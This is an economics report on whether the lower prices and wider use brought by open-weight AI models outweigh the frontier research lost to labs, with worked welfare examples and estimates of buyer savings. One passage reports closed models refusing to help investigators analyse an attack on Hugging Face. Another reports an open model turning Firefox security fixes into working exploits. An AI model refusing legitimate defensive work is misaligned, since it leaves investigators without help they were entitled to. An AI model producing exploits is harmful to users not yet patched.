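# Weighing open-weight AI: gains in access, competition and deployment against lost frontier research

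## What open-weight models are and why their effect on research is disputed

An open-weight AI model is one that anyone can download and run. People can use a closed model only through the company that built it or its licensed partners. Open-weight models have spread widely since Meta released Llama in 2023, mostly because they are cheap and users can run them as they like. Their effect on research is disputed. The most capable models come from a handful of companies, the frontier labs, which spend very large sums on development and hope to earn the money back by selling access. If cheap open models take some of those sales, the labs may do less research, and the people it would have helped would miss out on benefits without knowing it. US officials took up the argument in the summer of 2026, when they considered banning open models and decided against it, according to Mozilla's *The State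 of Open Source AI* (2026), a survey by the organization behind Firefox.

### Weights, training and inference

A large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT and Claude, is essentially a huge collection of numbers. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* explains that a training algorithm works through vast amounts of text and adjusts these numbers, called weights, until the model can predict text well. The weights hold much of what the model has learned. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, nearly all of them weights. Anyone with the file of weights and enough hardware can run the model.

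Inference means running a trained model to produce output. Software splits the user's text into tokens, each about a word or part of one, and the model produces its answer one token at a time. Developers usually bill by the million tokens and charge more for output than for input. In late 2026 Anthropic charged $10 for input and $50 for output with its Fable 5.1 model, and $2 and $10 with the cheaper Sonnet 5.5, according to Sacra's *Anthropic*, an investor-research profile. At those prices, a 2,000-token summary of a 10,000-token document costs 20 cents with Fable 5.1 and 4 cents with Sonnet 5.5. Costs add up when a program reads a company's entire code base and tests its own changes, because it makes a great many such calls to the model.

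A closed model's weights stay on servers that the developer or its partners control. Users send requests through an app or an application programming interface (API) and receive only the answers. The developer sets the price and can withdraw the model. With an open-weight model, users can choose where to run it and can retrain it for a special purpose. Few users own the hardware needed to run a model with trillions of parameters, so many pay an inference host, a company that runs other people's open-weight models and sells access by the token. For example, the American host Fireworks sells access to Kimi K3 on machines in the United States.

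*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares closed and open-weight models using an index of test scores. On December 3, 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest score among closed models, and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro had the highest among open-weight ones. Anthropic's main closed rivals are OpenAI and Google, which also publish open-weight models but keep their best ones closed. Other large open-weight developers include DeepSeek, Alibaba, Z.ai and Xiaomi in China, and Amazon and Meta in the United States.

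### Open weights are not open source

Most open-weight models are not open source, though people often call them that. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, has also published a definition for AI. It requires that anyone be free to use, study, modify and share the system for any purpose without permission. It also requires the developer to provide the weights, the complete code for training and running the model, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. The developer must describe data that it cannot legally share, but need not release it. Mozilla checked sixteen notable open releases in August 2026 and found that none described its training data in this much detail.

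Some models, built mainly for research, do meet the stricter standard. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026), a lecture by a researcher who helped build one of them, lists OLMo from the institute Ai2 and Pythia from the group EleutherAI. It places Nvidia's Nemotron models partway to the standard because Nvidia releases much of their training data but not all.

For prices and competition, the license matters more than the missing data. DeepSeek uses the permissive MIT license, which lets any host sell access to the model without paying the developer. Other developers have begun to restrict large hosts. Kimi K3 and Meta's Muse Spark Open require a separate agreement from inference services above a threshold of $20 million, though Lambert remarks that much of this kind of license language has never been tested in court. So any host can sell access to many open-weight models, but only smaller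 hosts can sell some of the best ones without a separate agreement. A developer that collects fees from large hosts recovers part of its costs, which puts it between the open and closed cases.

### A large fixed cost and a smaller running cost

Developing a frontier model costs a great deal before it earns any revenue, and the training run that produces the final weights accounts for only a small part of that cost. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026), writing for the research group Epoch AI, estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, and that only about a tenth of this went into the final runs of models it released. The rest paid for experiments, generating training data, and other research. Final runs also took a small share of this kind of spending at two Chinese developers that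 gave figures in stock-market filings, with 23% of $141 million at MiniMax and 12% of $216 million at Z.ai. By Epoch AI's count, OpenAI has committed to about $50 billion of computing in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget, but that figure covers all its computing and is not directly comparable with the $5 billion for research and development.

Most of the money buys knowledge of what works. A competitor that picks up this knowledge from a leader's publications, from rumor, or by studying the leader's model can skip many of the experiments. It can also train its own model on the outputs of the leader's, which is called distillation. Denain and Wu reasoned that followers would therefore spend a larger share of their budget on final training runs. MiniMax fits this prediction but Z.ai does not, and they consider the evidence inconclusive because the sample has three companies.

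Copying a trained model's weights costs almost nothing, but running the model costs much more. In *Can AI companies become profitable?*, Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho (2026) estimated OpenAI's accounts for the four months from August to December 2025, when GPT-5 was its leading model. Revenue was about $6 billion and inference computing cost about $4 billion, leaving a gross profit of $2 billion. OpenAI had spent about $5 billion on research and development in the four months before GPT-5's launch.

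These estimates roughly imply that a host with the same computing bill but no research to pay for could have charged a third less than OpenAI and still covered its computing. To recover the $5 billion as well, OpenAI would have needed $9 billion in revenue, 50% more than it took in. Both figures leave out salaries and marketing. The $5 billion is only a rough guide, because Sevilla and colleagues chose the four-month window for illustration and some of that research will also serve later models. But on any reasonable accounting, a price has to be much higher to cover research as well as inference. Hosts that all sell the same open-weight model only have to cover inference, and competition among them pushes the price toward the cost of running the model.

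### The old dilemma: using knowledge or paying for it

Economists knew this problem long before AI. In *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, Arrow (1962) observed that passing on information usually costs very little, so once someone has discovered a better method of production, society does best if everyone can use it for no more than the cost of transmission. But a discoverer who must give the method away has, in Arrow's words, "no incentive for investment in research". In a market economy, the discoverer earns a return by keeping others out through a patent or secrecy, and to the extent that this succeeds, people use the discovery less than they should.

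Arrow saw that a firm can never keep information entirely to itself, because productive use reveals some of it and employees take what they know to other firms. Closed models leak information too. Customers never receive the weights, but every answer they buy reveals a little about the model, and distillation collects that information on a large scale. Arrow also saw that the dilemma depends on who pays. If the reward for invention came from somewhere other than charges to users, as it would in what he called an ideal socialist economy, free access would do no damage to research. Frontier labs still depend on charges to users, since the investors who cover their losses for now expect later sales.

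William Nordhaus turned the dilemma into a problem with a solution. Nordhaus (1967), in *The Optimal Life of a Patent*, described information as "expensive to produce but cheap to reproduce", and a book of 1969 set out how long a patent ought to last. Budish, Roin and Williams (2016), in *Patents and Research Investments*, give a modern version. Suppose a research project costs c and succeeds with probability p. Success yields a yearly profit π for as long as the firm has the market to itself, which is either the patent term t or the useful life of the invention T, whichever is shorter. The firm goes ahead only if

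p × min(t, T) × π ≥ c.

A longer term brings in projects that would otherwise fail this test, but it also prolongs high prices on inventions that firms would have made anyway. The best term is the one at which a slight extension would gain as much from new projects as it would lose by prolonging those high prices.

Two hypothetical projects each have an even chance of success, a useful life of 20 years and a monopoly profit of $20 million a year. Each successful project would be worth $40 million a year to society at competitive prices but only $35 million at monopoly prices, because some people who would benefit from the product could not afford it. The cheap project costs $40 million and needs four years of monopoly protection, while the expensive one costs $100 million and needs ten. Lengthening protection from four years to ten makes the expensive project viable, which adds an expected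 net value of $275 million. It also extends the monopoly on the cheap project by six years, for an expected loss of $15 million. The longer term is clearly better in this case, but if the expensive project did not exist, the same change would only lose $15 million.

The effect therefore depends on how many projects would become profitable if the patent term were slightly longer, which economists have been unable to measure. Budish and colleagues reviewed nearly half a century of work and concluded that there is "essentially no credible empirical evidence" on how research investment responds to patent length. Studies of legal changes in Japan and across 60 countries found no measurable increase in domestic research. This is limited evidence against an effect, because firms develop technology for a world market and one country's law may barely change what they expect to earn. Using data on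 cancer drug trials, Budish and colleagues estimated that an extra year of protection might raise research investment by 7 to 24%, but the estimate relies on an assumption they call very strong.

### How far the comparison with patents goes

A frontier lab has something like a patent term, which runs from the day it releases a model until an open-weight model of equal ability appears. During that time, anyone who wants that level of performance must buy it from the lab or from another closed developer. For Claude Fable 5.1 this period lasted 64 days by Raschka's measure, until Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on November 4, 2026. A lead can be worth money even without legal protection. In *First Mover Advantages and Optimal Patent Protection*, Scherer (2014) criticized Nordhaus's theory for leaving out the advantages of being first.

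But that 64-day period depends on how fast other developers work and whether they decide, for their own commercial reasons, to publish their weights. No legislature set it, and a government that wanted to lengthen it would have to restrict releases or slow down those developers, both of which are harder than changing a number in a statute.

A closed model's lead also ends differently from a patent. Competitors may copy an invention once its patent expires, but when an open-weight model catches up with a closed one, the closed model's weights remain secret. The open-weight model is a separate model that another company paid to develop. That company's spending is also research, and an analyst who counts only what the frontier labs lose will miss it. It is unclear how much of the loss this spending offsets. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic alone spent more than ten times as much on computing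 in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined.

The harm an open-weight model does to a lab also depends on how quickly the lab's own models age. GPT-5 was OpenAI's leading model for four months, and Sevilla and colleagues attribute that short period to outside competition, noting that Google's Gemini 3 Pro, a closed model, had arguably overtaken it within three. In the formula above, T may be as short as t, and protection that outlasts a model's useful life is worth nothing to its owner. An open-weight model that arrives in the fifth month does little harm if closed rivals would have taken the lab's customers by the fourth anyway, but a good deal of harm if older models go on earning money at lower prices for a year or two. Much of the disagreement about open weights is over which of these cases is closer to the truth.

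Mozilla reported in July 2026 that open models handle about a third of real-world AI use but receive 4% of the revenue. The dispute remains unsettled because this gap could be an enormous saving for users or income that research has lost. It is probably some of each, since many of those users would have bought less, or nothing, at closed-model prices.

The question is whether the gains from open-weight models, in lower prices, stronger competition and wider use, are worth more than the research that frontier labs would have done with the revenue they lose. The estimates that follow leave out security harms, which are separate but real. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, for example, includes an October 2026 report that Z.ai's GLM 5.3 turned security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users had received the updates.

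## Define the comparison: which decision, which alternative, whose gains

Whether open-weight models do more good than harm depends on which decision is being judged. A company deciding whether to publish one model needs a different calculation from a government deciding whether to ban open weights. The effect of either decision is the difference between what happens with it and what would have happened without it (the counterfactual). Much of the argument over open weights comes from people assuming different counterfactuals without stating them.

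### Four decisions and their counterfactuals

The first case is a company that releases a single model. If Moonshot had not released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November 2026, users could still have downloaded Kimi K3, then about three months old, and another developer would probably have published a model as good as K3.1 Pro soon afterward. The release therefore caused lower prices and lost sales for the labs only during the period before that other model would have appeared.

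That time may be getting longer. According to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), Z.ai missed its planned November release of its next flagship model, partly because OpenAI and Anthropic have become better at blocking distillation. A US rule that took effect on November 19 restricts Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in overseas data centers and could delay the model into 2027. Moonshot usually leaves six months between major releases and expects that gap to grow to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing. These details come from unnamed people familiar with the companies. If the details are right, each release now matters more than it did in the summer, because the next one is further off. But Z.ai published a smaller model that same week, and says it matches models about three times its size.

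The comparison should also reflect what a ban could realistically achieve. Hedlin (2026) points out in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese, so a US ban would mainly affect foreign products. It could not remove copies that people have already downloaded, and users in other countries would carry on using the models. In *Open Models, Closed Minds*, Stout (2026) doubts that a ban could stop Americans from downloading new ones. Putting a company on the Entity List, the government's main export blacklist, limits what Americans may sell to that company but does not stop them from using files it has published. The president's emergency economic powers exempt informational materials, and courts relied on that exemption when they blocked parts of the 2020 restrictions on TikTok. Rules for hosts and other services would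 have a better chance in court. A ban would therefore probably leave open models available to determined users, while large American companies would avoid them. Frontier labs would win back some American customers and few foreign ones.

Some American users would lose the ability to do work that closed models refuse, as well as a low price. When OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026, closed models refused to do much of the analysis of the attack because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) recounts that Hugging Face instead ran Z.ai's GLM 5.2 on its own hardware and did in hours what would usually take days.

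An analyst also cannot assume that China would keep releasing open-weight models without a ban. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, argues that Beijing has not decided how to balance openness against control, and Uren cites reports that it is considering export restrictions. If China stopped the releases itself, an American ban would change little. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, reports that as of mid-October Washington had put no open-weight developer on the Entity List over distillation. Zhou describes a mix of procurement bans, technical defenses and support for American open models.

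Developers can respond to a government's openness requirement in ways other than publishing the models they would have built anyway. *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (Qiu, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) analyzes a developer that is penalized if its model falls below a legal threshold of openness. The developer can meet the threshold, stay closed and pay the penalty, or keep the model off the market, in which case nobody gains. In this analysis, developers with better models generally prefer to stay closed, because such models sell well without outside improvements. A requirement would therefore meet the most resistance from the labs whose models people most want opened.

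Openness rules can also change prices. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a developer that sells model access to a company building an application, knowing that a rival model will arrive later. Using the model teaches the company how to get more out of it, which makes switching less attractive. If this learning is strong enough, the developer charges a low fee at first to encourage use, and withholds some technical information that would also make the rival's model easier to adopt. If a rule requires full openness, the developer can no longer keep the customer, so it charges a high fee before the rival arrives. The application company then invests less in the early period. Society is worse off if the loss from this lower investment exceeds the later gain from easier switching, which the paper calls an openness trap.

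The trap looks like a special case. With the numbers Xu and colleagues use to illustrate it, their formulas produce the trap only when learning is within about 4% of the strongest level they allow. At weaker levels, the rule helps or makes no difference. They also hold the quality of the underlying models fixed, which leaves out any effect on frontier research.

A subsidy can pay for developing open models or help people pay to use models. Hedlin wants the United States to make safer open-weight models a national priority, which would mean subsidizing development. The analyst has to ask what developers would have published without the money, and what else the money could have bought. If a subsidized American model replaced an equally good Chinese one, users would see little change in price, and the case for the subsidy would rest on security or national influence. But the money would at least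 pay for research directly, which is the way out of the dilemma Arrow described. Subsidizing use is less reliable, because developers can raise their fees in response. Xu and colleagues find cases in which the fee rises by more than the subsidy, so customers pay more, and the developer also becomes less open.

### How NTIA and CSET framed the question in 2024

The US government made its most systematic attempt at this comparison in 2024, when the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, reviewed open-weight models for the White House. NTIA set out to measure marginal risks and benefits, meaning those that open weights add. Its *Background* chapter gives three conditions for counting an effect as marginal. The effect must differ between open and closed models, exceed that of other technology such as search engines or small AI models,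 and come from future releases, beyond what people can already do with published weights.

The last condition is the hardest to meet, because researchers mostly study models that have already been released. The review acknowledged that "quantifying the marginal risks and benefits is extremely difficult", as quoted in Nextgov's *NTIA advocates open AI model weights in report to White House* (2024). NTIA's *Policy Approaches and Recommendations* chapter advised the government not to restrict open weights for now, but to gather evidence and keep the option of restricting some later.

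NTIA's *Competition, Innovation, and Research* chapter covers lost research in a single sentence, which notes that reliance on open models might reduce the incentive for capital-intensive research. NTIA expected open weights to have little effect on the most advanced part of the industry, because few developers had enough computing power to compete there. That expectation was reasonable in 2024, but it is harder to defend now that an open-weight model has caught up with a leading closed one in 64 days.

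While the review was under way, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) published an analysis of what might happen if the government left open models unregulated. CSET grouped the effects by what a reader might care about most, such as research, national security or the distribution of power in the industry. Under research, it listed wider participation as a benefit and lost developer revenue as a risk, because developers might then invest less in expensive projects. It did not try to weigh the benefits against the risks, and warned readers not to judge by which list was longer.

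CSET also wrote that the open AI ecosystem was mostly in the United States and allied countries, which might help the US use it better than its adversaries could. Since 2025 the strongest open-weight models have come from Chinese labs, according to the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank. An analyst who uses a 2024 conclusion about American interests has to check whether it depended on who was making the models.

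One Commerce Department rule exempted published weights from export controls because their economic and social benefits "currently outweigh the risks", according to *The open weight paradox*, an essay on the forum LessWrong. The government began to rescind the rule in May 2025. The rule's comparison covered risks from the models themselves and left out research that labs might give up.

### Most of a price cut is a transfer

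Suppose a lab sells 100 units of a closed model at $10 each, and each unit costs $2 to run. Hosts then start selling an equally good open-weight model, with the same running cost, at $4 a unit. All the lab's customers switch, and total use rises to 150 units.

The lab loses $8 of gross profit on each of 100 units, or $800. Users save $6 on each of the 100 units they were already buying, or $600. They also buy 50 more units, each worth between $4 and $10 to them, since they buy these units at $4 but did not at $10. If demand follows a straight line between those prices, the extra units are worth $7 each on average, which is $3 more than their price, so users gain another $150. Consumer surplus, the difference between what users would have been willing to pay and what they did pay, therefore rises by $750. Hosts earn $2 on each of 150 units, or $300. Society gains $750 plus $300 minus $800,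 or $250, before any effect on research.

Of the lab's $800, its former customers get $600 and the hosts get $200. Economists call this a transfer, because the money changes hands without making society richer or poorer. Society's $250 gain comes entirely from the 50 extra units, each worth $7 on average and costing $2 to run, so there would have been no gain if use had stayed at 100 units.

The result therefore depends heavily on how much extra use a lower price brings. If use rises to 250 units, society gains three times as much:

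| | Use stays at 100 units | Use rises to 150 | Use rises to 250 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lab | −$800 | −$800 | −$800 |
| Users | +$600 | +$750 | +$1,050 |
| Hosts | +$200 | +$300 | +$500 |
| Society, before any effect on research | $0 | +$250 | +$750 |

The rise to 250 units corresponds to a price elasticity of one, so use grows in proportion as the price falls and total spending stays at $1,000. The table, however, assumes a straight-line demand curve. A curve with an elasticity of one at every price bends inward, which reduces the users' gain to about $916 and society's to about $616. The lab loses $800 in both cases, so an analyst cannot work out society's gain from the lab's accounts and needs a measured price elasticity.

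The example assumes that the hosts have no other costs and that every customer leaves the lab. In practice, the hosts have to pay staff and keep spare machines, which reduces their $300 gain, and some customers would stay with the lab, perhaps at a lower price. If the lab matched the $4 price and kept every customer, it would lose $500 instead of $800, the hosts would earn nothing, and society would still gain $250.

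### Three common errors

Counting only the benefits to users and hosts can make a transfer look like a net gain. In the 150-unit case, those benefits total $1,050, but $800 of that came from the lab. Xu and colleagues avoid this error by adding all the companies' profits to consumers' gains, so license fees cancel out.

Critics of open models can make the opposite error by counting the lab's lost revenue as a loss to society. The lab's revenue falls by $1,000, but it saves $200 in running costs, and others receive the remaining $800. Society loses only if the lab then drops research worth more than the $250. Stout quotes the view of Dean Ball, head of strategic futures at OpenAI, that open-weight models are "inherently decelerationist" because they discourage investment in frontier models. That could be true, but showing it requires estimating how much investment falls and what the lost investment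 would have produced.

Stout replies that if customers switch, the market has decided that the frontier model is not worth the extra price. This is a good answer to a lab that wants protection for its own sake, but the decision to switch does not show whether frontier research was worth having. Customers compare what the two models can do today, and they have little reason to pay more for research that will mostly help other people.

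The last error is to compare a decision with a world that has no open models. Suppose the figures in the 150-unit case are monthly, and another developer would have released an equal model three months later. Over a year, the first release then adds $750 to society's gains rather than $3,000, and costs the lab $2,400 rather than $9,600. This error exaggerates both the benefit and the damage, so people on either side can make it without noticing.

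### Whose gains count

The $250 is a gain for the world, but governments usually care most about their own citizens. An open letter published by Microsoft (2026) defends open weights as "giving Americans greater control over the technology they rely on". President Xi Jinping, by contrast, has presented China as a provider of international public goods in AI, according to the Atlantic Council. NTIA's *Geopolitical Considerations* chapter mixes the two views, counting rivals' military use of American models as a cost and closer ties with allies and developing countries as a benefit.

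If the lab and the hosts in the 150-unit case are American, and Americans receive 40% of the users' gain, the United States loses $800 through its lab and gains $300 through its users and $300 through its hosts. It is $200 worse off, while the rest of the world gains $450. The United States would have a net gain only if its users received more than two-thirds of the $750 that users gain in total. If the hosts were foreign as well, it would lose $50 even if every user were American. A country with users but no frontier lab gains in every case, at least until any lost research affects it.

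This explains why an American official and an official from a country without a lab can draw opposite conclusions from the same figures. Even so, a ban may not be in America's interest. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) compares a ban to the US tariffs on Chinese electric cars. By its account, the tariffs raised prices and reduced choice for American buyers, while Chinese makers quickly came to dominate other markets. Similarly, a ban would take the low price away from American users without winning back the lab's foreign customers.

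Stout thinks the most plausible case against Chinese open models is a trade complaint that a state-backed rival is selling below cost to damage an American industry. Such a complaint needs evidence of underpricing and injury. Predatory pricing also usually requires a way to raise prices later, and Stout finds it hard to see how a developer that gives its models away could do that.

The choice between present and future users can also reverse a result. Today's users get the lower prices, while the benefits of lost research would mostly have come later. Suppose the lab responds to its $800 loss by dropping a project that would have been worth $400 to users five years from now, net of its cost. An analyst who counts only present users still finds a gain of $250, but one who gives future users equal weight finds a loss of $150. If the analyst discounts future benefits at 10% a year, the $400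 is worth about $248 today, which leaves a gain of about $2.

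## Estimate what buyers save by switching to open models

Most of what buyers save from a price cut is income that someone else loses, so the size of the saving affects both sides of the comparison. Two teams of economists estimated it in late 2025 with data from OpenRouter, a platform where software developers buy access to hundreds of models. After connecting once, a developer can send requests to a frontier lab's closed models or to dozens of inference hosts that sell open-weight ones. OpenRouter charges the seller's price plus a fee of about 5.5%. It publishes prices and daily token counts for both open and closed models, so it is one of the few places where outsiders can see what buyers choose.

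### What buyers chose in 2025

In *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, Nagle and Yue (2025) matched OpenRouter's figures for May to September 2025 with the models' scores on standard tests. Open models accounted for about 21% of the tokens processed on OpenRouter and about 4% of the revenue. On average, they cost 16% as much as closed models and scored 90% as high on GPQA, a test of PhD-level science questions. In the week of September 14, Anthropic's models earned $2.7 million on OpenRouter, while DeepSeek's earned $76,000, the most of any open models.

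Open models were also catching up faster. In the first half of 2024, an open model took an average of 27 weeks to match the best closed model's score on GPQA, and a year later the average was 13 weeks.

Nagle and Yue then asked whether price and test scores could explain why buyers used open models so little. In a statistical comparison, buyers used 63 to 88% fewer tokens from an open model than from a closed model with the same price and scores. This is a correlation, and it became statistically insignificant when Nagle and Yue let the effect of test scores differ between open and closed models. But buyers were either paying for something that price and scores did not capture or failing to notice a better deal.

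### From dominated choices to $24.8 billion

To estimate the savings, Nagle and Yue looked for closed models that were "dominated", meaning that an open model available in the same week both scored higher and cost less. For example, Alibaba's open model Qwen 235B beat GPT-4.1 by 75% to 67% on GPQA and by 52% to 46% on a coding test. Qwen cost $0.18 per million input tokens and GPT-4.1 cost $2.00, yet GPT-4.1 was still used far more. A company sending GPT-4.1 a billion input tokens a month was paying $2,000 for something it could apparently have had for $180.

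Nagle and Yue simulated moving all use of each dominated closed model to an open one over 14 weeks from June to August 2025. Several open models often qualified, so they tried choosing the best performer, the cheapest, and the one with the best ratio of performance to price. They ran the simulation separately for each of four tests. On average, 92% of closed models were dominated, and these handled 79% of closed-model tokens. Switching cut the average price by 71%, from $1.72 to $0.50 per million tokens, and raised the average score by 14%.

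Depending on the rule and the test, the simulated saving ranged from 57.4% to 80% of spending, with a middle value of 70.6%. The range leaves out one combination in the appendix that cuts the price by 84.6%. OpenRouter's sales over the 14 weeks were about $49 million, or $182 million a year, so the yearly saving on the platform would be $104 million to $146 million.

They then scaled this up to everyone who buys model access through an API, using three estimates of total spending. The first started from a survey by the investment firm Menlo Ventures and assumed exponential growth. The second used the number of tokens Google said it processed, and the third used estimates of OpenAI's API revenue. For the last two, they calculated what fraction of the company's business went through OpenRouter and assumed the same fraction held for the whole market.

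The first three rows of this table are their results, which range from $20.1 billion to $48.3 billion a year. They prefer the $24.8 billion in the first row. The rows after the third apply the same percentages to smaller estimates of the market.

| Basis for total spending in 2025 | Total spending | Saving at 57.4% | Saving at 70.6% | Saving at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Menlo survey, exponential growth | $35.1 billion | $20.1 billion | $24.8 billion | $28.1 billion |
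| Google's token count | $42.7 billion | $24.5 billion | $30.2 billion | $34.2 billion |
| OpenAI's API revenue | $60.4 billion | $34.7 billion | $42.6 billion | $48.3 billion |
| Menlo survey, power-law growth | $24.9 billion | $14.3 billion | $17.6 billion | $19.9 billion |
| Menlo survey, straight-line growth | $21.2 billion | $12.2 billion | $15.0 billion | $17.0 billion |
| Menlo figures read as yearly rates | $9.5 billion | $5.5 billion | $6.7 billion | $7.6 billion |

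The largest estimate is hard to believe. Nagle and Yue put OpenAI's API revenue at an annual rate of $2.0 to $2.4 billion in mid-2025, which would be at most 4% of a $60.4 billion market. OpenAI had a small share of sales on OpenRouter, probably because most of its customers buy from it directly, and the method assumes that its share was equally small elsewhere.

The preferred estimate depends on the curve used to project spending. Nagle and Yue took Menlo's figures to mean that buyers spent $3.5 billion in 2024 and $8.4 billion in the first half of 2025. On their exponential curve through those two points, spending more than triples to $26.7 billion in the second half. Their appendix also fits power-law and straight-line curves to the same points, which reduce the middle estimate to $17.6 billion and $15.0 billion, respectively.

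It is also unclear what Menlo measured. In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) describe the same figures as a rise from $3.5 billion at the start of 2025 to $8.4 billion by the middle of the year. These seem to be annual rates of spending at two dates. If so, and if growth continued at the same pace, buyers spent about $9.5 billion in 2025 and the possible saving was about $6.7 billion. The preferred figure could therefore be nearly four times too high, even if all of Nagle and Yue's findings on OpenRouter are right.

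### What buyers had already saved

Nagle and Yue also estimated how much open models were already saving buyers. They assumed that open models did not exist and moved each one's users to the cheapest closed model that scored at least as well. This raised total spending by 1.0 to 3.5%, or $350 million to $1.23 billion a year in their $35.1 billion market. By this estimate, the savings from open models so far were at most about a tenth as large as the savings still available.

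One reason is that few buyers used open models, and those who did spent little. The other is that many of them could have switched to a cheap closed model, such as one of Google's Gemini Flash Lite series. Open models earned about 4% of revenue, so a 1.0 to 3.5% increase in total spending means their users would have paid roughly 25 to 85% more. If those users had paid the average closed-model price, six times the open one, total spending would have risen by more than 20%.

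The sixfold gap therefore reflects which closed models people were buying more than what open models saved them. Nagle and Yue acknowledge that buyers could save some of the $24.8 billion by moving to newer and cheaper closed models. A company that switches from GPT-4.1 to a better and cheaper closed model has less left to save by moving to an open one, and the savings from that switch can't be credited directly to open weights.

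The smaller figure is closer to what an analyst needs to judge a ban, since a ban would take away savings people already make. The $24.8 billion mainly measures what would happen if buyers chose differently among existing models. But the reverse exercise keeps closed models' prices fixed, and labs might have charged more without open competitors. It also leaves out anyone running an open model on their own computers.

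### The price gap at equal test scores

Averages can mislead when open and closed models differ in quality. To account for this, Demirer and colleagues compared 152 models on an index that combines eight tests, and estimated how price varies with the index score, the amount of text a model can take in, and whether the model is open. At the same score, open models were about 90% cheaper. The estimate ranges from 85 to 91% depending on whether the comparison also accounts for a model's age and developer. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, a later version by Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis published in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives* in 2026, repeats the figure of about 90%.

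This agrees with Nagle and Yue's price gap and is better evidence for it, because it compares open and closed models with the same score. It is also compatible with the small savings in the reverse exercise. The 90% figure describes typical models, whereas a buyer forced to leave an open model would look for the cheapest closed one that could do the job. Closed models vary enormously in price, and the cheapest were not much more expensive than the open ones.

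The two papers agree less on how much people used open models. Demirer and colleagues report that the open share of OpenRouter's tokens rose from about 25% in January 2025 to 45% in August, then fell back to 25% by December as buyers took up a cheap closed coding model from xAI. Nagle and Yue never found it above 30% between May and September. Demirer and colleagues also say elsewhere in their paper that the share was consistently below 30%, so the 45% figure calls for some caution.

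### How much more people buy when prices fall

The price elasticity of demand is the percentage by which use rises when the price falls by 1%. Demirer and colleagues estimated it from 32,539 observations, each covering one host's sales of one open model on one day. A simple comparison across models gave 0.55, which is too low because better models tend to be both more expensive and more popular. So they compared hosts selling the same model on the same day, allowing for lasting differences between the hosts, and got an elasticity of 1.11, with a margin of error from about 0.7 to 1.5.

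That number measures customers moving between hosts. A host that cuts its price can take business from others selling an identical model, but not if they all cut their prices at once. Demirer and colleagues therefore expect the elasticity for the whole market to be substantially smaller. Customers may not have chosen some of the switching themselves, because OpenRouter sends more requests to cheaper hosts by default.

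In the earlier example, where the price fell from $10 to $4 and the elasticity was one, society gained about $616. If the elasticity is one half instead, use rises from 100 units to only about 158, society gains about $251, and total spending falls from $1,000 to $632. If demand across the market responds this weakly, a price cut mostly moves money from sellers to buyers, at least in the short run.

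Demirer and colleagues also judged the Jevons paradox unlikely for computing in the short run, though many people in the AI industry expect it. In this paradox, a more efficient technology makes a resource so cheap that people use more of it in total. That would require an elasticity above one for the whole market. Demirer and colleagues left open the possibility that it happens over several years, as companies find new uses for cheap models.

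Paid token use on OpenRouter rose 44-fold between the weeks of January 5 and November 16, 2026, while the average price fell by 83% and spending rose 7.6-fold (EconoTimes, *OpenRouter Paid Token Use Rose 44-Fold as Average Prices Fell*, 2026). The article also reports that a measure of price elasticity fell from 5.5 in the second quarter to 1.2 in the fourth. But this measure is based on totals, so it attributes to lower prices some growth that had other causes, such as better models and new kinds of software. The fall in the measure suggests that those other causes were large. In the latest four weeks, use rose by 39% and spending hardly changed, which is what an elasticity near one would produce.

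### Why buyers might pay more

Nagle and Yue say a dominated choice need not be a mistake. They describe the $24.8 billion as the value that buyers implicitly place on everything other than price and test scores. Suppose a company stays with GPT-4.1 because it is more reliable in daily use, and that reliability is worth more than the extra $1.82 per million tokens. Forcing the company to switch would lower its bill but leave it worse off. If instead the company has never heard of Qwen, switching would gain it the full $1.82. The true benefit of switching lies between nothing and the full saving, depending on how many buyers are in each position.

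They list reasons of both kinds. A buyer may have tuned its software to one model's habits, or may want an established supplier that it can sue if something goes wrong. Other buyers mistakenly believe, for example, that a Chinese model running on an American host's machines sends their data to China. According to MIT Sloan, Nagle considers the cost of switching a valid concern. The estimate of about $25 billion leaves out this cost, which varies greatly between companies. For a small customer, a few days of an engineer's time could easily cost more than a year's savings.

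Evidence from closed models suggests that test scores do not reflect everything buyers care about. In 2025 Anthropic released Claude 4 Sonnet, which scored better than Claude 3.7 Sonnet at nearly the same price. Many customers switched, but Demirer and colleagues found that demand for the older model remained substantial. Both models came from Anthropic, so those customers cannot have been avoiding open models or unfamiliar suppliers. Demirer and colleagues think the two models differed in ways that public tests do not capture. Some customers may also not have got around to switching.

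Nagle and Yue's method also counts a model as dominated fairly easily, because it uses one test at a time. An open model that beats a closed model on science questions but loses to it on coding can still replace it in the science simulation. Fewer choices would count as dominated if the open model had to win on all four tests. The share of closed-model tokens that went to dominated models was 71% on GPQA and 87% on the coding test.

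Price per token is also an imperfect measure of cost. If one model needs twice as many tokens as another to finish a task, it costs twice as much at the same price per token. Nagle and Yue also assume that buyers pay the lowest price any host charges, although they found similar results with the median price. Cheap hosts may be slower, and Demirer and colleagues note that hosts can run slightly different versions of the same model, for example by storing its weights less precisely.

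### How far OpenRouter represents the market

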